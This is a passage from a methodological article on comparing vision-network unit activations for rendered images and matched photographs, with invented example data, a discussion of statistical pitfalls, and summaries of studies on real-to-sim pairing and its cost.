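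That is almost the same as the 0.70 for 3DB. The two studies used different networks and images, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Still, it shows that 15% disagreement is not unusual even between two versions of one photograph. To find out how much of the disagreement came from rendering, a researcher would need to photograph the 3DB scenes twice, run both sets of photographs through the same network, and compare the results.

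### Matched pairs for a single unit

A researcher can use the same procedure for a unit by recording its activation for both images of every pair. They can then plot the renders' activations against the photographs' and fit a straight line. Here are invented results for two units:

| Scene | Unit E, photograph | Unit E, render | Unit F, photograph | Unit F, render |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatchback, front | 2 | 2.0 | 10 | 12 |
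| Hatchback, side | 6 | 3.2 | 12 | 10 |
| Van, front | 4 | 2.6 | 2 | 4 |
| Van, side | 8 | 3.8 | 4 | 2 |

For unit E, the correlation is 1, the slope is 0.3 and the intercept is 1.4. Ordering the four scenes by activation gives the same result for both kinds of image, but activation varies much less between renders. The side view raises it by 4 in photographs and by only 1.2 in renders. A researcher using renders would correctly conclude that the unit responds more strongly to side views but would underestimate the difference.

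The slope equals the correlation multiplied by the standard deviation for renders divided by that for photographs. Random variation in the photographs can flatten the line, but it also lowers the correlation. A high correlation with a low slope therefore means that the unit's activations vary less across renders than across photographs. As long as the scenes resemble the ones they photographed, the researcher can estimate the effect in photographs by dividing the effect measured in renders by the slope, here 1.2/0.3 = 4.

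Unit F responds more strongly to side views in photographs and to front views in renders, even though the correlation and slope between the two sets of activations are both 0.88 and the intercept is 0.82. The correlation is high only because the unit responds much more strongly to the hatchback than to the van in both. Subtracting each car's average activation leaves −1 for the front and +1 for the side in photographs, and the reverse in renders. The correlation is then −1. The researcher should therefore also compare the tuning curves, both for each object and averaged over objects.

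Where possible, the researcher should fit the line to the unit's inputs, because the threshold can distort the slope and intercept. With ten independent pairs, a measured correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.34 to 0.95, which narrows to about 0.72 to 0.86 with 100 pairs. The real uncertainty is often larger because pairs that share an object, such as ten views of one mug, are not independent.

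### Repeated photographs as a ceiling

The researcher can estimate how well any render could do by photographing each scene twice, removing the object and putting it back in between. The correlation between a unit's responses to the first and second photographs indicates how much agreement to expect. If it is 0.9 but the correlation between responses to photographs and renders is only 0.6, the renders are missing something that affects the unit's responses.

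The repeat photographs also provide a baseline for the slope. Plotting responses to the second photographs against responses to the first would give a slope of about 0.9 rather than 1, because random variation in the first set flattens the line. A slope of 0.9 for renders would therefore not indicate a weaker response to them.

The ceiling depends on how the researcher repeats the photographs. If nobody touches the camera or the object, the two photographs differ mainly in sensor noise. Putting the object back by hand adds placement errors like those in the 3DB test. Using a second phone adds differences in lenses and image processing. If renders fall below the ceiling for putting the object back by hand but reach the ceiling for using a second phone, they are about as close to a photograph as a photograph from another phone is.

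### Errors in the matching

A photograph and its render are never perfectly aligned. Chen and Negrut (2024), in *Instance Performance Difference*, compared photographs of artificial lunar terrain with renders of it. Shadows in the photographs hid some rocks that were visible in the renders, and the rocks' positions did not line up exactly. Chen and Negrut had to write a program to match the rocks between the two images.

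They then scored how well a detector's box fitted each rock in both images, from 0 to 1, and averaged the absolute differences between the two scores. With a detector trained on photographs, the average difference was 0.23 for renders that used a general-purpose model of surface reflection and 0.32 for renders that used the Hapke model, which represents how planetary soils reflect light. The renders with the general-purpose model were therefore closer to the photographs for this detector, but both figures include the effect of misalignment.

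*Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) acknowledges the same problem in driving scenes, where disagreement between a detector's results reflects both geometric errors and the appearance gap. A researcher probing a unit can estimate the effect of geometric errors by moving or turning the object as far as it might have been misplaced, then rendering the scene again. If a two-degree turn changes the unit's activation by 0.1, but its activations for the photograph and the original render differ by 2, misplacement of that kind is not the main cause of the difference.

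*RoboSnap* (2026) compares renders with the original camera frames on several properties, including matches between small local features and the overall distribution of colours. A small shift of the object hardly changes the colour distribution, so a large difference in that distribution suggests a mismatch in materials, light or the camera.

### Pairs built from scans

A search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that reports these statistics for single units. The closest is *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026), which pairs KITTI photographs with renders from Virtual KITTI 2. It runs both through frozen driving networks, one that predicts the steering angle and two that mark the drivable area and the lane lines. It compares the networks' outputs and also measures distances in a space of concepts, which gives some information about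 the networks' internal processing but not about individual units.

*Unreal Robotics Lab* (2025) recreated photographs in a simulator and compared the features that networks computed for the two versions. The cosine similarity between the features, which is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction, averaged 0.71. It is hard to say whether this is high or low without the score for two photographs of the same scene.

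Scanning has made it easier to produce matching renders and photographs. For *RenderBench*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt real, mostly indoor scenes as editable 3D models. They released 12 of the 14 scenes they attempted, with 1,496 pairs of video frames. With these pairs, they tested programs that use photographs of a place to restyle simple renders of it. The best program reduced the visual difference between the renders and the real video, measured using network activations, from 0.27 to 0.12.

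If restyling a render changes a unit's preferred view, the researcher can compare both versions with the unit's activations on a photograph of the same scene. This shows which version was closer to the photograph, at least for that scene, which restyling alone can't do.

Results can differ greatly between networks even for the same pairs of rendered images and photographs, so a researcher who finds good agreement in one network should not assume it in another. In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) used a network trained on street photographs to render views that matched other photographs it had not seen, then ran three object detectors on both. FCOS3D lost more than half its average precision on the rendered views, while BEVFormer had the smallest loss.

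### Cost and coverage

Each pair takes far more work than a render. *Omni-Scan* (2025) describes a two-armed robot that scans objects automatically, but each object takes about 84 minutes, most of it computing time, and the study covers 17 objects. Rebuilding a room takes longer. According to Qiu and colleagues, the earlier Aria Digital Twin collection has 200 recorded sequences but only two spaces, which its makers had to scan in detail and finish by hand.

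Scans that reproduce a scene well may also be hard to use in an experiment. Qiu and colleagues note that methods that learn a scene's appearance from photographs generally don't produce clean, separate objects that a researcher can edit. To draw a tuning curve for material, the researcher needs to change the material in both the render and the real scene. Eight views of ten objects in three materials would take 240 photographs, and somebody would have to repaint or remake every object.

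*Fake or Real, Can Robots Tell?* (2025) compares photographs of real objects with photographs of 3D-printed copies. One model, Qwen 2.5 VL, wrote captions that scored 1.43 on average for the real objects and 0.60 for the copies. A researcher could use printed copies to test, without renders, how much a unit depends on an object's surface.

The scenes that researchers can rebuild are also a biased sample, because some kinds of scene are harder to render than others. Lindström and colleagues left out night scenes and heavy rain because the rendering method could not handle lens flare and spray. Qiu and colleagues list fluids, deformable objects and outdoor crowds among the things that remain difficult. A unit that responds similarly to renders and photographs of mugs and bowls in one studio may still respond differently to a render and a photograph of a wet car at night.

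Researchers also have no established way to tell from a reconstruction's quality whether results from it will hold. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), a paper on comparing robot control programs in scanned scenes, describes the lack of a validated quality measure for this purpose as an open gap. For now, a researcher with a budget for 100 pairs would do better to spread them over the objects, materials and lights that the conclusion covers than to photograph one object from 100 angles. They should also choose the scenes before looking at the unit's activations, to avoid regression to the mean.

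Newer networks still need this kind of test. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset*, Leinberger (2026) found that ResNet-50 did much worse on renders from Unreal Engine than on standard photograph collections, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 had a much smaller drop. As with PUG, the renders and photographs show different scenes, so rendering may explain only part of the drop.
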